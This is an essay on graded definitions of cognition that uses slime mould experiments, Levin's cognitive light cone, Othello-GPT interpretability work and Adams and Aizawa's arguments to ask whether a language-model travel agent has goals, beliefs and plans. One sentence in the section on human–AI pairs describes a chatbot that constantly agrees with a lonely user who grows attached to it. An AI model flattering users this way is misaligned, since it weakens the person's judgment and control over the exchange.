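# Graded definitions of cognition and what they can say about the capacities of AI systems

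## What the definition says and what it is asked to decide

Cognition includes activities such as perceiving, remembering, learning and deciding. Psychologists first studied it in people and then in other animals. Some researchers now define it broadly enough to cover single cells, brains and machines, which they say have it to different degrees, with no single line between having it and lacking it. Philosophers and scientists increasingly use such graded definitions in arguments about artificial intelligence, where the questions tend to be specific.

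Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a program built around a language model, to book a trip from Amsterdam to Lisbon for under 300 euros. The agent searches for flights, rejects the cheapest because it leaves before the first train, tries a neighbouring airport and buys a ticket from there. Most people would say that the agent wanted a ticket under the limit, believed that the first flight left too early and planned around the problem. Does the agent really have a goal, beliefs and a plan, and would a definition of cognition settle that question?

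In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat cognition as "a graded capacity to sense, process, and act upon information" so that they can compare cells, brains, artificial agents and groups of humans working with AI on common terms. The travel agent easily qualifies because it takes in fares and timetables, processes them and makes a payment. It therefore has some cognition, but this answers a broader question than the one about the trip.

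### Where the wording comes from

The formula has a long history in psychology. In *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), which many regard as the founding book of its field, Ulric Neisser defined cognition as all the processes that transform, reduce, elaborate, store, recover or use sensory input. He included these processes even when no relevant stimulus is present, as when someone pictures a room from memory. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf quotes the passage in *What is cognition?*, by Bayne, Brainard and colleagues (2019), a collection of eleven researchers' conflicting accounts of the word.

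Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist who studies animals, defined cognition as the mechanisms an animal uses to "acquire, process, store, and act on information" about its surroundings. She included perception, learning, memory and decision making. Nakajima (2024) notes in *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* that many researchers who compare cognition across species use her definition.

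Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, applied Shettleworth's definition to bacteria, while remarking that Shettleworth may not have had microbes in mind. A single cell of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has more than 10,000 chemical receptors, and their combined output changes the direction its flagella rotate, and so how it swims. Lyon also added a purpose to the definition. In her version, an organism uses its information-processing mechanisms to become familiar with its surroundings, value them and interact with them to serve "existential goals", the most basic of which are survival, growth and reproduction.

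The differences between these versions matter for the trip. Shettleworth's definition includes storage, which the formula of Solé and colleagues does not list separately. They also leave out the restriction to animals and Lyon's clause about survival. A booking program therefore meets their definition but not Lyon's, because it has no survival at stake. Their wording also varies. Their introduction describes the capacity to "respond to" information, which is a weaker requirement than acting upon it because many things respond to information.

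Every version also depends on the word "information". Nakajima objects that the definition is circular if information means knowledge. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) provides one way to avoid this circularity by defining information as a difference that makes a difference to how a system regulates its dealings with its environment. On that reading, a fare of 280 euros is information for the travel agent because it leads to a purchase, whereas a fare of 320 euros would not.

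### Graded, organisation-based, substrate-independent

The definition in *Cognition spaces* has three features that people often run together.

The definition is graded: one system can have more cognition than another, and no point on the scale marks where cognition begins. The comparison need not be numerical. Solé and colleagues position systems relative to one another in a space they state is not metric, so the positions can't show that one system has twice the cognition of another. Some definitions are graded only above a minimum. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) describes cognition as a continuum but counts a living system as cognitive only if it meets four criteria together. These include regulating behaviour by feedback, keeping internal conditions within the range needed for survival, and changing in response to past encounters.

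The definition is also organisation-based, which means it classifies a system by how its parts and processes fit together and what they do with information. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, illustrates the general point with assembled things such as a cell or a motorbike. Their components could be arranged in a great many ways, but very few of those arrangements hold together and do anything. For cognition, the relevant organisation is how sensing connects to memory and memory to action.

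Finally, the definition is substrate-independent, meaning that it applies to a system whatever its material. Farnsworth illustrates this with *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism. In principle, someone could write out its whole behavioural repertoire as an algorithm and build that algorithm in silicon circuits, which would embody the same information as the molecules of the living cell. This is a thought experiment, and Farnsworth still holds that only organisms have autonomous agency so far. Substrate-independence allows the definition to be applied to machines but does not determine the result.

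Existing definitions can have some of these features without the others. Dodig-Crnkovic's definition is based on organisation and graded from bacteria to great apes, but it is not substrate-independent, because she restricts cognition proper to living systems. She attributes only "proto-cognition" to alloys and gels that store traces of what has happened to them. On her account, the travel agent would have no cognition, however intricate its organisation.

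Nakajima's definition errs, if it errs, in the opposite direction. He calls anything that changes its state in relation to external states a "cognizer", and his examples include an electron and a billiard ball. That is substrate-independent to the limit and requires no particular organisation. (He reserves a higher grade, cognition by means of signs, for living things and human-made machines with the right internal structure.)

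Barbara Webb, who works on animal behaviour and robotics, offers a definition based on organisation but not graded in the collection by Bayne and colleagues. She proposes that cognition is "the ability to use a model", that is, to look ahead through the likely results of different actions. Her definition separates cognitive systems from others by how they select their actions.

### Cognition in general, particular capacities, and consciousness

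The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, another of the eleven contributors in Bayne and colleagues, regards "cognition" as a generic term for better-defined things such as learning, memory, attention and categorisation. In her view the word only points towards an area of research. Lyon likewise breaks bacterial cognition into a toolkit of eight capacities. *Reframing cognition* (2021), a research programme on cognition in simple organisms, points out that scientists can study each tool relatively independently. A cognitive capacity, in this sense, is one specific ability, such as remembering, believing or planning. Suddendorf warns that evidence for one human-like process in an animal need not be evidence for another. The same caution applies to software. An agent might remember every fare it has retrieved and plan nothing, and a single position on a scale of cognition would hide that difference.

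Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it has cognition. Consciousness usually means subjective experience, that there is something it is like to be the system. The primatologist Richard Byrne, also in Bayne and colleagues, defines cognition as acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information, whether or not any of it is conscious. Dodig-Crnkovic defines cognition, sentience and consciousness separately, and says that bacteria have cognition but no subjective experience. So someone who is certain that no computer program feels anything can still ask whether the travel agent has beliefs about flights.

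### Goals, beliefs and plans

The three words in the trip question need working definitions, and each has a loose and a strict use. Lyon tabulates both uses for a range of capacities, under the headings of a broad biological sense and a narrow human sense.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, even when circumstances change and the usual route fails. In Lyon's broad sense, a goal can be implicit in what an organism needs to keep existing, while in the narrow sense it must be explicit to the agent. Farnsworth adds that the system has to embody the standard its behaviour serves, which he calls an objective function. The travel agent's 300-euro limit came from the user, and whether that disqualifies it depends on how much weight one gives to a goal's origin.

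A belief is a state that represents how things are, can be mistaken, and guides what the system does in light of its goals. If the airline moves the early flight to a later hour and the agent, working from the old timetable, still rejects it, the outdated departure time functions as a false belief. Lyon's narrow column lists "beliefs and desires", while the broad column lists only directedness toward an object. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient plausibly has that directedness without having beliefs and desires.

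Planning is choosing actions by working out beforehand what they would lead to. Webb explains it through a distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. A "model-free" learner stores a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. A "model-based" learner also stores what each action leads to, so it can run through alternative sequences and find one that ends at its goal. The two can behave identically for a long time, but when the world or the goal changes, the model-based learner can adjust quickly while the model-free learner continues out of habit. An agent that always tries a second airport after a failed search may have only the habit. If it tries the second airport because it has worked out that the train gets there in time, it is planning. Lyon's broad sense requires only a change in behaviour based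 on what usually comes next, which is anticipation without planning.

On the broad readings, even a bacterium has something like a goal and an expectation, and it would be odd to deny that the travel agent does too. The dispute is over the narrower readings, and a definition that requires only sensing, processing and acting gives no basis for choosing between them.

### What is inside the travel agent

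A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, and it produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the end. Further training turns it into a system that answers questions and follows instructions, though on its own it still only outputs text.

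A second piece of software turns a language model into an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. For the trip, the harness passes the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a line of text in the format of a flight search. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, and this loop continues until there is a ticket or the harness stops it. A language-model agent is thus a language model connected to tools, memory and a loop that lets it act over many steps. The results of its actions reach the model mostly as more text. They change its weights only if developers later use records of such episodes for training.

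The agent's words are weak evidence about what it believes, because a model trained on human writing will produce sentences about wanting and believing whether or not it wants or believes anything. Researchers therefore also look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They train small classifiers, called probes, to read one piece of information from those numbers, such as a departure time. They also use causal interventions, in which they change an internal state and observe whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

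Van Duijn and colleagues explain both with an experiment on the board game Othello. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes still recovered the full state of the board from its activations. But these probes were fairly complex, so they might have computed the board themselves from a cruder record of the moves. The same year, Nanda and colleagues removed most of that doubt by showing that much simpler, linear probes also succeed, provided they are trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" on each square instead of black from white.

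In the intervention, the researchers edited the network's internal board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. So the network was using the information, which a probe by itself cannot establish. This matters because a belief, as defined above, has to guide behaviour. The matching test for the travel agent would be to find the activations that carry the departure time, alter them, and see whether it books a different flight.

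Researchers could still disagree about what a clean result shows, because they start from different views of what it takes to have a mind. Solé and colleagues treat cognition as a matter of degree and compare systems by their position in cognition spaces, diagrams with a few dimensions of organisation. On the threshold view, a system is cognitive only if it has some particular feature, such as internal representations. This view belongs to what *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* calls the "definition-first approach". Others tie agency to self-maintenance, the activity by which a system keeps itself existing as an organised whole. Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally.

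## The case for treating cognition as a matter of degree

The case for a graded definition comes mostly from biology. Its holders argue in four steps:

1. Some organisms without neurons remember, correct their own behaviour by feedback and learn.
2. Animals do these things too, partly with molecular machinery that they inherited from ancestors without neurons.
3. Between such organisms and animals there is no point where cognition begins, except one that somebody picks.
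4. The differences between a cell, a dog and a person are therefore differences of degree and of organisation.

The biologist Michael Levin, who co-wrote *Cognition spaces*, is a prominent defender of this view. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he assumes that every capacity grew out of simpler versions, and he rejects the idea of a "true cognition" that belongs only to humans. He also thinks researchers can harm science as much by refusing to attribute cognition as by seeing minds everywhere. In his view, it is a mistake to refuse to describe a cell as remembering something if that description would have helped a researcher predict and control the cell.

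Pezzulo and Levin (2026) add an argument from embryology in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. Every person starts as an egg cell, which seems to be a matter of chemistry and physics, and embryologists know of no step at which the chemicals suddenly acquire a mind. Anyone who thinks there is a sharp line between having a mind and not having one must therefore say where in a person's development it falls.

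To show that cognition differs only in degree, defenders of this view need evidence that simple organisms already have some of it. Gradual change alone is not enough, because small steps can produce a new ability, as when a caterpillar turns into a butterfly and becomes able to fly.

The young field of basal cognition collects that evidence by studying sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in living things without a nervous system, and in some with very simple ones. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, trace the name in its present use to a 2018 workshop in Austria. They insist that it refers to a method, not a special kind of cognition. Researchers find the simplest organism that shows a capacity, work out the principles, and test them on more complex organisms. Lyon and Cheng want to identify discontinuities as well as continuities, so the method doesn't guarantee the conclusion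 its practitioners tend to favour.

### Learning in a single cell

Much of the best evidence comes from *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould that lives in forest litter. It is a single cell with millions of nuclei and crawls by extending projections called pseudopods. *Habituation in non-neural organisms* (Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour, 2016) tested whether the mould can habituate, or learn to ignore a harmless, repeated stimulus.

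Researchers put each slime mould in a dish where a short bridge of agar gel led to food. The gel was plain for 200 slime moulds, contained quinine for 140 and contained caffeine for 70. Quinine and caffeine are bitter substances that slime moulds avoid, but the doses were low enough to do no damage. Each slime mould crossed a fresh bridge every day for five days.

On the first day, the slime moulds with a plain bridge entered it after about an hour and needed another hour to cross. Those that met quinine waited two and a half hours and then took four hours to cross, on a very narrow pseudopod instead of a broad one. Those that met caffeine waited almost five hours but then crossed at normal speed. Over the following days both groups entered sooner and spread wider, and the quinine group eventually crossed twice as fast. By the sixth day their pseudopods were as broad as those of slime moulds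 on plain gel, though some hesitation remained.

Tiredness or a general dulling of the cell's receptors could produce the same result, so Boisseau and colleagues gave some of the trained slime moulds the other repellent on day six. These reacted as strongly as slime moulds that had never been exposed to a repellent, which rules out both explanations. After two days of bridges without repellent, the quinine group was as averse to quinine as on day one, while the caffeine group had only partly regained its aversion to caffeine. Psychologists call it habituation when an animal's response to one stimulus, but not to others, declines with repetition and returns after a rest.

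It is less clear what the cell stores. CNRS, the French research organisation behind much of this work, reported in *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them* that the memory could be the repellent itself, which the cell absorbs and keeps. Levin accepts this and describes such early forms of memory as direct rather than representational. But absorption may not fully explain the memory. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* repeated the quinine experiment and confirmed habituation after four days, but also found that the slime mould's network of internal tubes had changed from a tree shape to a mesh. Disrupting that network altered the learned behaviour, which shouldn't happen if only the absorbed chemical matters.

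A sceptic can say that a cell that is full of salt and no longer reacts to it has changed chemically but learned nothing. The natural reply is that every memory is a physical change, even in brains, and that it counts as memory because it lets the past affect later behaviour. By that standard, memory is very common. In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of the slime mould research, Reid (2023) defines memory as the means of storing and retrieving information, and accepts that the computer he is writing on has it.

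According to Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?*, Audrey Dussutour's team cut slime moulds into more than 4,000 pieces, trained half of them to tolerate salt, and let trained and untrained pieces fuse. The whole fused cell showed habituation if even one of its pieces had been trained. Reid objects that fused slime moulds are one cell with mixed contents, so it is wrong to say that one individual learned from another. The salt result is also less firm than the quinine result. Reid reports a later study by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues in which slime moulds that met salt repeatedly became more likely to avoid it, the opposite of habituation. Smith-Ferguson's team suggests that more salt may have built up in their slime moulds than in the earlier ones.

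### Anticipation and choice

Habituation only requires a record of what has already happened. Saigusa and colleagues, whose work Reid also describes, looked for something closer to expectation. They exposed slime moulds to short bouts of cold, dry air, which slows their crawling, at regular intervals such as once an hour. After three bouts, the slime moulds slowed down when the fourth was due, although the air stayed warm. The slowing faded when no more bouts came, but a single bout up to six hours later brought it back. Reid suggests that the cell may keep time by its own rhythmic contractions, as rats seem to time intervals with an internal oscillator, but nobody had tested this when he wrote.

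Reid and his colleagues tested the slime mould's choices with a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide how long to try two slot machines before settling on the one that seems to pay better. In their version, two strips of gel with different amounts of food led in opposite directions, and the organism could extend into both before abandoning one. The researchers compared its behaviour with ten possible rules, ranging from "keep moving the way you just moved" to the mathematically optimal strategy. The best fit was a rule of middling complexity in which the organism explores each arm with a probability proportional to the number of rewards found there so far. Pigeons, rats and people follow a similar pattern in some experiments. Following this rule requires something like a tally of past rewards but doesn't require working out future consequences, so it is a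 case of decision-making without planning.

Nobody has convincingly shown associative learning in *Physarum*. This is learning to connect two stimuli, as Pavlov's dogs connected a signal with food. Reid discusses the only published claim for it, in which slime moulds appeared to associate cold with food. Critics replied that the slime moulds might just have grown used to the cold, and that temperature affects their metabolism and speed anyway. Reid also mentions newer evidence of associative conditioning in amoebae, which are single cells too. Unless that evidence holds up, associative learning remains a serious candidate for a boundary between animals with brains and other organisms.

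### Why neurons make a poor boundary

These experiments weaken the case for the most familiar dividing line, between organisms with and without a nervous system. In Lyon and Cheng's example, the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the single-celled *Paramecium* and the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* all find their way to better surroundings by comparing the chemicals around them now with those of a moment ago. Each needs a short-term memory to do this. The worm has 302 neurons and the other two have none, so a line drawn at neurons separates organisms that are doing the same thing.

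Bacteria and neurons also share some signalling machinery. Cells in colonies of *Bacillus subtilis* coordinate by electrical signals that depend on ion channels, the pores that neurons use to produce their own signals. Reid repeats a common view among these researchers, that neurons mainly made older forms of signalling faster. The gain in speed is large. Lyon and Cheng report that a chemical signal would take about 40 seconds to drift the length of a cell the size of *Paramecium*.

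Organisms with and without brains even make some of the same mistakes. In one experiment that Reid describes, slime moulds showed no preference between two options that balanced food concentration against exposure to light. When the researchers added a third option that was worse than either, the slime moulds began to prefer one of the original two. Shoppers are prone to the same inconsistency, and earlier explanations of such irrationality referred to dopamine and particular brain regions. Slime moulds have no brain, so their inconsistency needs another explanation, and the inconsistency of animals with brains may need one too.

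Solé and colleagues propose that such different bodies can all compute through reservoir computing, a technique engineers first developed for artificial neural networks. An input disturbs a system with rich internal dynamics, and because the disturbance lingers, the system's state carries traces of recent inputs. A simple mechanism can then turn that state into a response that depends on the past. In a slime mould, the lingering disturbance is a pattern of flow and tension in the cell. They think basal cognition may be reservoir computing in living matter, in which case how a system is organised would matter more than what it is made of.

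The evidence makes it hard to defend neurons as the boundary of cognition, but it doesn't show that every boundary is arbitrary. Someone could still require internal representations, for instance, and say that the slime mould has none. Someone could also accept all the experiments but reject the conclusion. Reid reports that Smith-Ferguson and Beekman, who study the same organism, would speak of forms of information processing instead of "cognition". No measurement of a slime mould could settle their disagreement with Lyon.

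### Where the scale starts and how machines get onto it

Defenders of the graded view disagree about how far down the scale of cognition goes. Lyon and Cheng hold that "all life engages in cognition", because staying alive depends on processing information about one's surroundings. Their scale therefore starts at the first living cell. Levin also includes the networks of genes and molecules inside cells, which can show simple forms of memory and learning. Yet *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis Ciure and Levin, 2025) adopts Lyon's definition, which refers to organisms.

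The biological argument relies on descent. Simple ancestors had simple capacities, which later organisms inherited and modified. Machines are a different problem because a language model doesn't descend from a cell, though one might say it inherits a great deal from human writing. The evidence from slime moulds can therefore show that cognition doesn't require neurons, but not that it doesn't require life. Levin and Solé need the further premise of substrate-independence to include machines. Lyon, who emphasises survival, can accept every experiment above and still limit cognition to living things.

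### Three maps instead of a definition

Solé and colleagues hope to make progress without agreement on where cognition begins. They compare the situation with biology, where scientists have never agreed on a definition of life. One response is to stop looking for necessary and sufficient conditions and instead place many cases in a space with a few dimensions, which biologists call a morphospace. The palaeontologist David Raup made the method famous in 1966 by describing coiled shells with a few geometrical quantities and plotting which shapes occur in nature. Real shells filled only part of the space, so biologists could ask why the rest was empty. Solé and colleagues ask the same question about cognition, using three separate spaces.

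The basal space is for systems without neurons, plus a few neural ones to mark its edge. Its axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and developmental complexity, which reflects how much of a system results from growth. The space includes bacteria, protozoa and slime moulds. It also includes engineered living things such as xenobots (small moving bodies that researchers build from frog cells) and organoids (clumps of cells that organise themselves into something like a miniature organ). Synthetic systems share a lower corner of the diagram, and much of the remaining volume is empty.

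The axes of the neural space are agency, computational complexity and the complexity of interactions between agents. Agency is how far a system maintains itself, and Solé and colleagues also give a formula for it. Animals vary widely in agency. An ant colony ranks high on interaction although each ant is fairly simple, and a honeybee colony combines interaction with more individual learning. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, mostly with little interaction. Swarms of robots and groups of programs that learn together rank higher on interaction, but their objectives still come from outside. The most noticeable feature of the map is the wide gap between artificial systems and organisms.

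The third space holds pairs of a human and an AI system. Two of its axes are the AI's cognitive complexity and the depth of the exchange, or how rich and lasting the flow of information is. Solé and colleagues describe the remaining axis inconsistently, as the human's feedback control over the interaction in their main text but as human cognitive complexity in the caption to their diagram. These are very different, since a brilliant person may exercise no control at all. Feedback control fits their discussion better. They distinguish instrumental pairs, such as a person with a robot vacuum cleaner, cooperative pairs, such as a person working with a language model, and integrated pairs, in which perception and decisions are spread across both. An integrated pair can go wrong if the human's control weakens, for example when a lonely person grows attached to a chatbot that constantly agrees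 with them. Solé and colleagues call the result a "humanbot" and point out that it doesn't require low intelligence.

### What an empty region can mean

Solé and colleagues think there are reasons for the empty regions. Evolution modifies what already exists and is limited by energy, so it has produced only a few of the possible designs. Engineers favour familiar materials and methods. Some combinations may be physically unstable. In the basal space, they interpret most of the empty area as room for things that nobody has built yet, especially combinations of living matter with an artificial environment. Organoids give some support to this interpretation. They usually stay shapeless in a uniform environment, but brain organoids grown in a chip with fluid flowing through it develop layers like those of the cortex.

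In the human–AI space, the region of high cognitive complexity and rich conversation was largely empty until large language models arrived. Before then, an observer could have wrongly concluded that a deep constraint on machines kept it empty. Explaining why a region is empty requires an argument beyond the fact that nothing is there now.

Calling a gap large is also a problem. The spaces are not metric, so the width of a blank area depends partly on how Solé and colleagues drew the diagram and which axes they chose. If agency means self-maintenance, programs that people can pause and copy without loss will fall at the low end, but on a different axis the same programs might sit next to animals.

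Solé and colleagues acknowledge that their maps show "gaps, discontinuities, and voids" rather than the continuum of complexity that some views of cognition suggest. They explain that real systems cluster because the dimensions aren't independent of one another. These gaps don't refute the graded definition, because a scale can have unoccupied stretches. In a town where everyone is either under five or over sixty, people's ages still differ by degree. But the gaps do weaken the argument from intermediate cases for machines, because there are few examples on the agency axis between today's artificial systems and organisms, whereas a series of organisms lies between the bacterium and the dog.

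### Grading by the size of a goal

A map with several axes doesn't show which system has more cognition overall. Levin's "cognitive light cone" comes closer to a common measure. In physics, an event's light cone contains the events that can affect it or be affected by it. Levin's version contains the events that a system can measure and tries to influence. He draws it with space along one axis and time along the other, and it extends back as far as the system remembers and forward as far as it can anticipate. Pezzulo and Levin now describe it mainly as the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue.

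A tick has a tiny cognitive light cone, since it senses and acts on only what is right next to it and remembers very little. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin doubts that anyone could get it to care about what will happen two weeks from now or several miles away. Pezzulo and Levin contrast a bacterium, whose cone covers the sugar concentration nearby, with a human who works to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond the person's own lifetime.

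The measure also applies to parts of a body. A cell in a salamander's limb has small goals of its own, such as keeping its chemistry within certain limits, but as a group the cells rebuild a whole limb after an amputation and stop when it is complete. Levin thinks they can do this because electrical signals join them into a network. He describes cancer as the reverse, in which cells lose contact with their neighbours and go back to pursuing the interests of a single cell. He therefore predicted that changing electrical communication should cause or suppress tumours. In tadpoles, changing the voltage of certain cells did make normal pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer, while the opposite change prevented tumours that human cancer genes usually cause. These results support the role of electrical signalling more directly than the idea that the cells' goals have shrunk, and a biologist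 could accept that role without accepting the claim about goals.

Pezzulo and Levin add other dimensions to the light cone, including how complex a goal is, how many ways the system has of reaching it, and how many other beings the system cares about. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, which makes the cone harder to use as a single scale. A honeybee navigates over long distances, but its cone covers little time. If another animal remembers for longer but never leaves its pond, neither cone contains the other, and there may be no answer to which animal has more cognition.

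### Grading by navigation

Levin and the physicist Chris Fields have a second proposal, which grades a system by how well it reaches its goals. It builds on a definition of intelligence they attribute to the psychologist William James, as the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proposal and extends it to artificial systems. In this proposal, a problem space is the set of states a system could be in, and a goal is a target position in that space. The system is competent to the degree that it can reach the target from different starting positions by actively reducing its distance from the target.

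The space need not be physical. Pezzulo and Levin describe the kidney tubules of newts, whose walls normally consist of eight to ten cells in cross-section. When researchers make the cells abnormally large, fewer of them form the same tube, and if the cells are huge, a single one bends around itself to form it. The cells reach the same shape by a different route, because one cell bending uses other molecular mechanisms than ten cells cooperating. Flatworms can take a route that is new to their species. Barium, which they don't encounter in the wild, destroys their heads, and they then grow new heads that tolerate it by changing the activity of a handful of their tens of thousands of genes. Hartl and colleagues argue that the worms don't have time to find the right genes by trial and error, so some shortcut, still unknown, must guide the search.

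To extend the account to artificial systems, Hartl and colleagues add a process they call remapping, in which a learning system rebuilds its internal version of the space it moves through as it takes in new information. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, does this when an animal enters an unfamiliar place. A language model's counterpart to this internal space is its set of embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text. The distances and directions between embeddings reflect relations of meaning. As the network processes a sentence, it adjusts the embeddings to fit the context, so "bank" has a different position in a text about rivers than in one about loans. Hartl and colleagues treat remapping and navigation by repeatedly reducing error as features of cognition in any material.

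The comparison fits some systems better than others. A diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators, starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains, which does resemble travelling towards a region of the space. The error is harder to identify in a language model. During training, it is the mismatch between the model's predictions and real text, but when the finished model writes a reply, there is usually no correct text to compare it with. Something like error reduction may reappear in an agent, which can look at a fare of 320 euros and search again, but the relevant space is then one of possible trips rather than word meanings.

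### The goal comes first

Both ways of grading start with the idea of a goal. Levin uses "goal" as control engineers do, so a thermostat has one if it acts to bring the room to a set temperature. Pezzulo and Levin say that a system needn't know what its goals are. Used this way, the word doesn't imply a human mind, but someone still has to determine which state, if any, the system is steering towards.

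The size of the light cone of the travel agent from Amsterdam depends on which goal we attribute to it. If its goal is to get the user to Lisbon next month, its cone spans more than a thousand kilometres and several weeks, which would make it much larger than that of Levin's dog, but if its goal is to produce a suitable next line of text, the cone hardly extends beyond the current exchange. The software and its behaviour are the same in both cases. The navigation account has the same difficulty, because we can't measure how far the agent is from the target until someone has specified the target. The account also needs a definition of "actively" that excludes cases like a marble in a bowl, which reaches the bottom from any starting point but which nobody would consider very competent.

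Levin concedes that finding out what a system's goals are is "non-trivial empirical work", especially when the system is unfamiliar. Biologists have done some of that work with salamanders. They have amputated limbs at many different places and seen growth stop each time at the same finished form, which is good evidence that the form is a target. They can then use the light cone to measure how large that goal is. If we applied the light cone to the travel agent without a comparable test, we would only be measuring a goal that somebody had already attributed to the agent.

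## The case for a dividing line

Under the graded definition, even a thermostat has some cognition. It senses the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the boiler on or off, which is all Solé and colleagues require. A defender of the graded view can accept this and say the thermostat has only a tiny amount of cognition. People who want a dividing line object that this makes the definition trivial. If thermostats have cognition, learning that something has it tells us almost nothing about what it can do or how it works.

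Vakarelov, in *The cognitive agent*, describes the problem as a "thinning" of the concept of cognition. As cognitive scientists extended their field from humans to bacteria, they kept the vague idea of cognition they had started with. He thinks, without a better definition, attributing cognition to bacteria risks making the concept trivial, while refusing to do so risks chauvinism. In his view, Shettleworth's definition points in the right direction but is too imprecise to settle such cases.

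Vakarelov's own definition avoids triviality while still allowing degrees of cognition. He defines cognition as the mechanisms by which an autonomous agent brings its internal information into closer agreement with its environment so that it can choose better actions. He compares this to a mathematician who has to prove a hard theorem step by step because, unlike a god, she can't see directly that it is true, and he argues that all cognition compensates for limits like hers. Systems can improve their information more or less well, but a thermostat doesn't do so at all, since its sensor is no more informative after ten years than on the first day. A graded definition can therefore exclude thermostats by adding a condition, but that condition sets a minimum for what counts as cognition.

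Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, make the other part of the case, arguing that sciences succeed when they group things by their underlying causes instead of by how they appear. Francis Bacon listed hot things to find what they had in common, and included sunlight, damp hay, quicklime sprinkled with water, and vinegar that burns the skin. These have no single cause, and explaining them all takes physics, chemistry and biology. Adams and Aizawa think that defining cognition by behaviour repeats Bacon's mistake. They imagine a program that stores every sensible conversation and looks up its replies. It could pass for a human in writing, but they deny that it would be cognitive, because looking up an answer is a different process from whatever happens in a person when they talk.

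Adams and Aizawa say the same of chess computers, which examined millions or billions of moves, while grandmasters' eye movements suggest that they consider only a few. This example is less convincing, because it is unclear how different two processes must be before only one counts as cognitive. Adams and Aizawa admit that cognitive scientists know little about the mechanisms of cognition, and they compare the field to planetary theory before Newton. At that stage, researchers can show that two processes differ but can hardly say which differences matter.

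### Meaning that does not come from a user

Adams and Aizawa also require a particular kind of content, where content is what a state or symbol is about. The printed word "cat" is about cats only because English speakers use it that way, so its content is derived. A thought about a cat has non-derived content because it doesn't depend on such a convention. They hold that every cognitive process must involve some non-derived content, although *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* makes clear that not every part of a cognitive state needs to have it.

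Adams and Aizawa defend this requirement against interpretivists. Suppose Mike's beliefs get their content from Ike's interpretation of him. Ike's interpretation must have content too, and if that comes from a third person, the same question arises about that person. At some point there must be content that nobody supplied, so Adams and Aizawa see no reason to deny that Mike's beliefs could have such content.

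This criterion easily excludes notebooks, road signs and the numbers on a thermostat's dial. It may also exclude plants. Lee reports in *What is cognitive about plant cognition* that sceptics doubt plants are cognitive because plants don't compute with representations that have non-derived content.

Bacteria are harder to exclude. Adams and Aizawa don't commit to one theory of where non-derived content comes from, but one they cite is the philosopher Fred Dretske's, on which a state means something if its function within the system is to indicate that thing. *E. coli* keeps a chemical record of its surroundings a moment ago and steers by it. Natural selection gave the record that function, without any user, so on this theory the bacterium seems to have non-derived content.

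According to *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, by Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, Adams now requires more, namely representations with intensionality, meaning that they present a thing under one description and not another. For example, someone can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H2O. This requirement probably excludes bacteria, but it may also exclude many animals whose learning psychologists have studied for a century.

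Trained networks are another difficult case. Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict legal moves, developed activations that stand for the squares of the board. No one specified which activations should stand for which square, and the network uses them in its predictions. A critic could still argue that their meaning derives from people, who wrote the notation for the moves the network receives. But this meaning depends on people much less directly than a notebook's depends on its owner, and the criterion doesn't specify how much dependence is too much.

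### Nervous systems

A line drawn at nervous systems is easy to apply. It includes jellyfish and nematode worms and excludes slime moulds, plants and every machine. But Adams and Aizawa themselves reject it as a definition. They say that being inside a brain can't be what makes a process cognitive, and that cognitive processes happen to occur almost exclusively there. Some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and digest it outside their bodies, and cognition could also have turned out to take place outside the body.

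*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who offers a harder case. Suppose you have exchanged letters with someone all your life and have never doubted that they have a mind. Harnad thinks that if your pen-pal turned out to be a machine, that fact alone would be an arbitrary reason to stop believing it had a mind. The stored list of conversations shows that you might still be wrong about the pen-pal, but your mistake would then be about how it produced the letters, and its lack of neurons would be irrelevant.

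### Flexible use of stored information

In a 2018 article, Adams compares plants that fold their leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops when its sensor detects an object. Both respond to information, but the plant, he writes, "thinks not, cognizes not". He accepts, however, that anticipating events would be the right kind of capacity for cognition. This suggests a third criterion, that a system must store information and use it flexibly instead of responding to each stimulus in a fixed way. Monkeys and crows meet this criterion, but garage doors, thermostats and reflexes do not.

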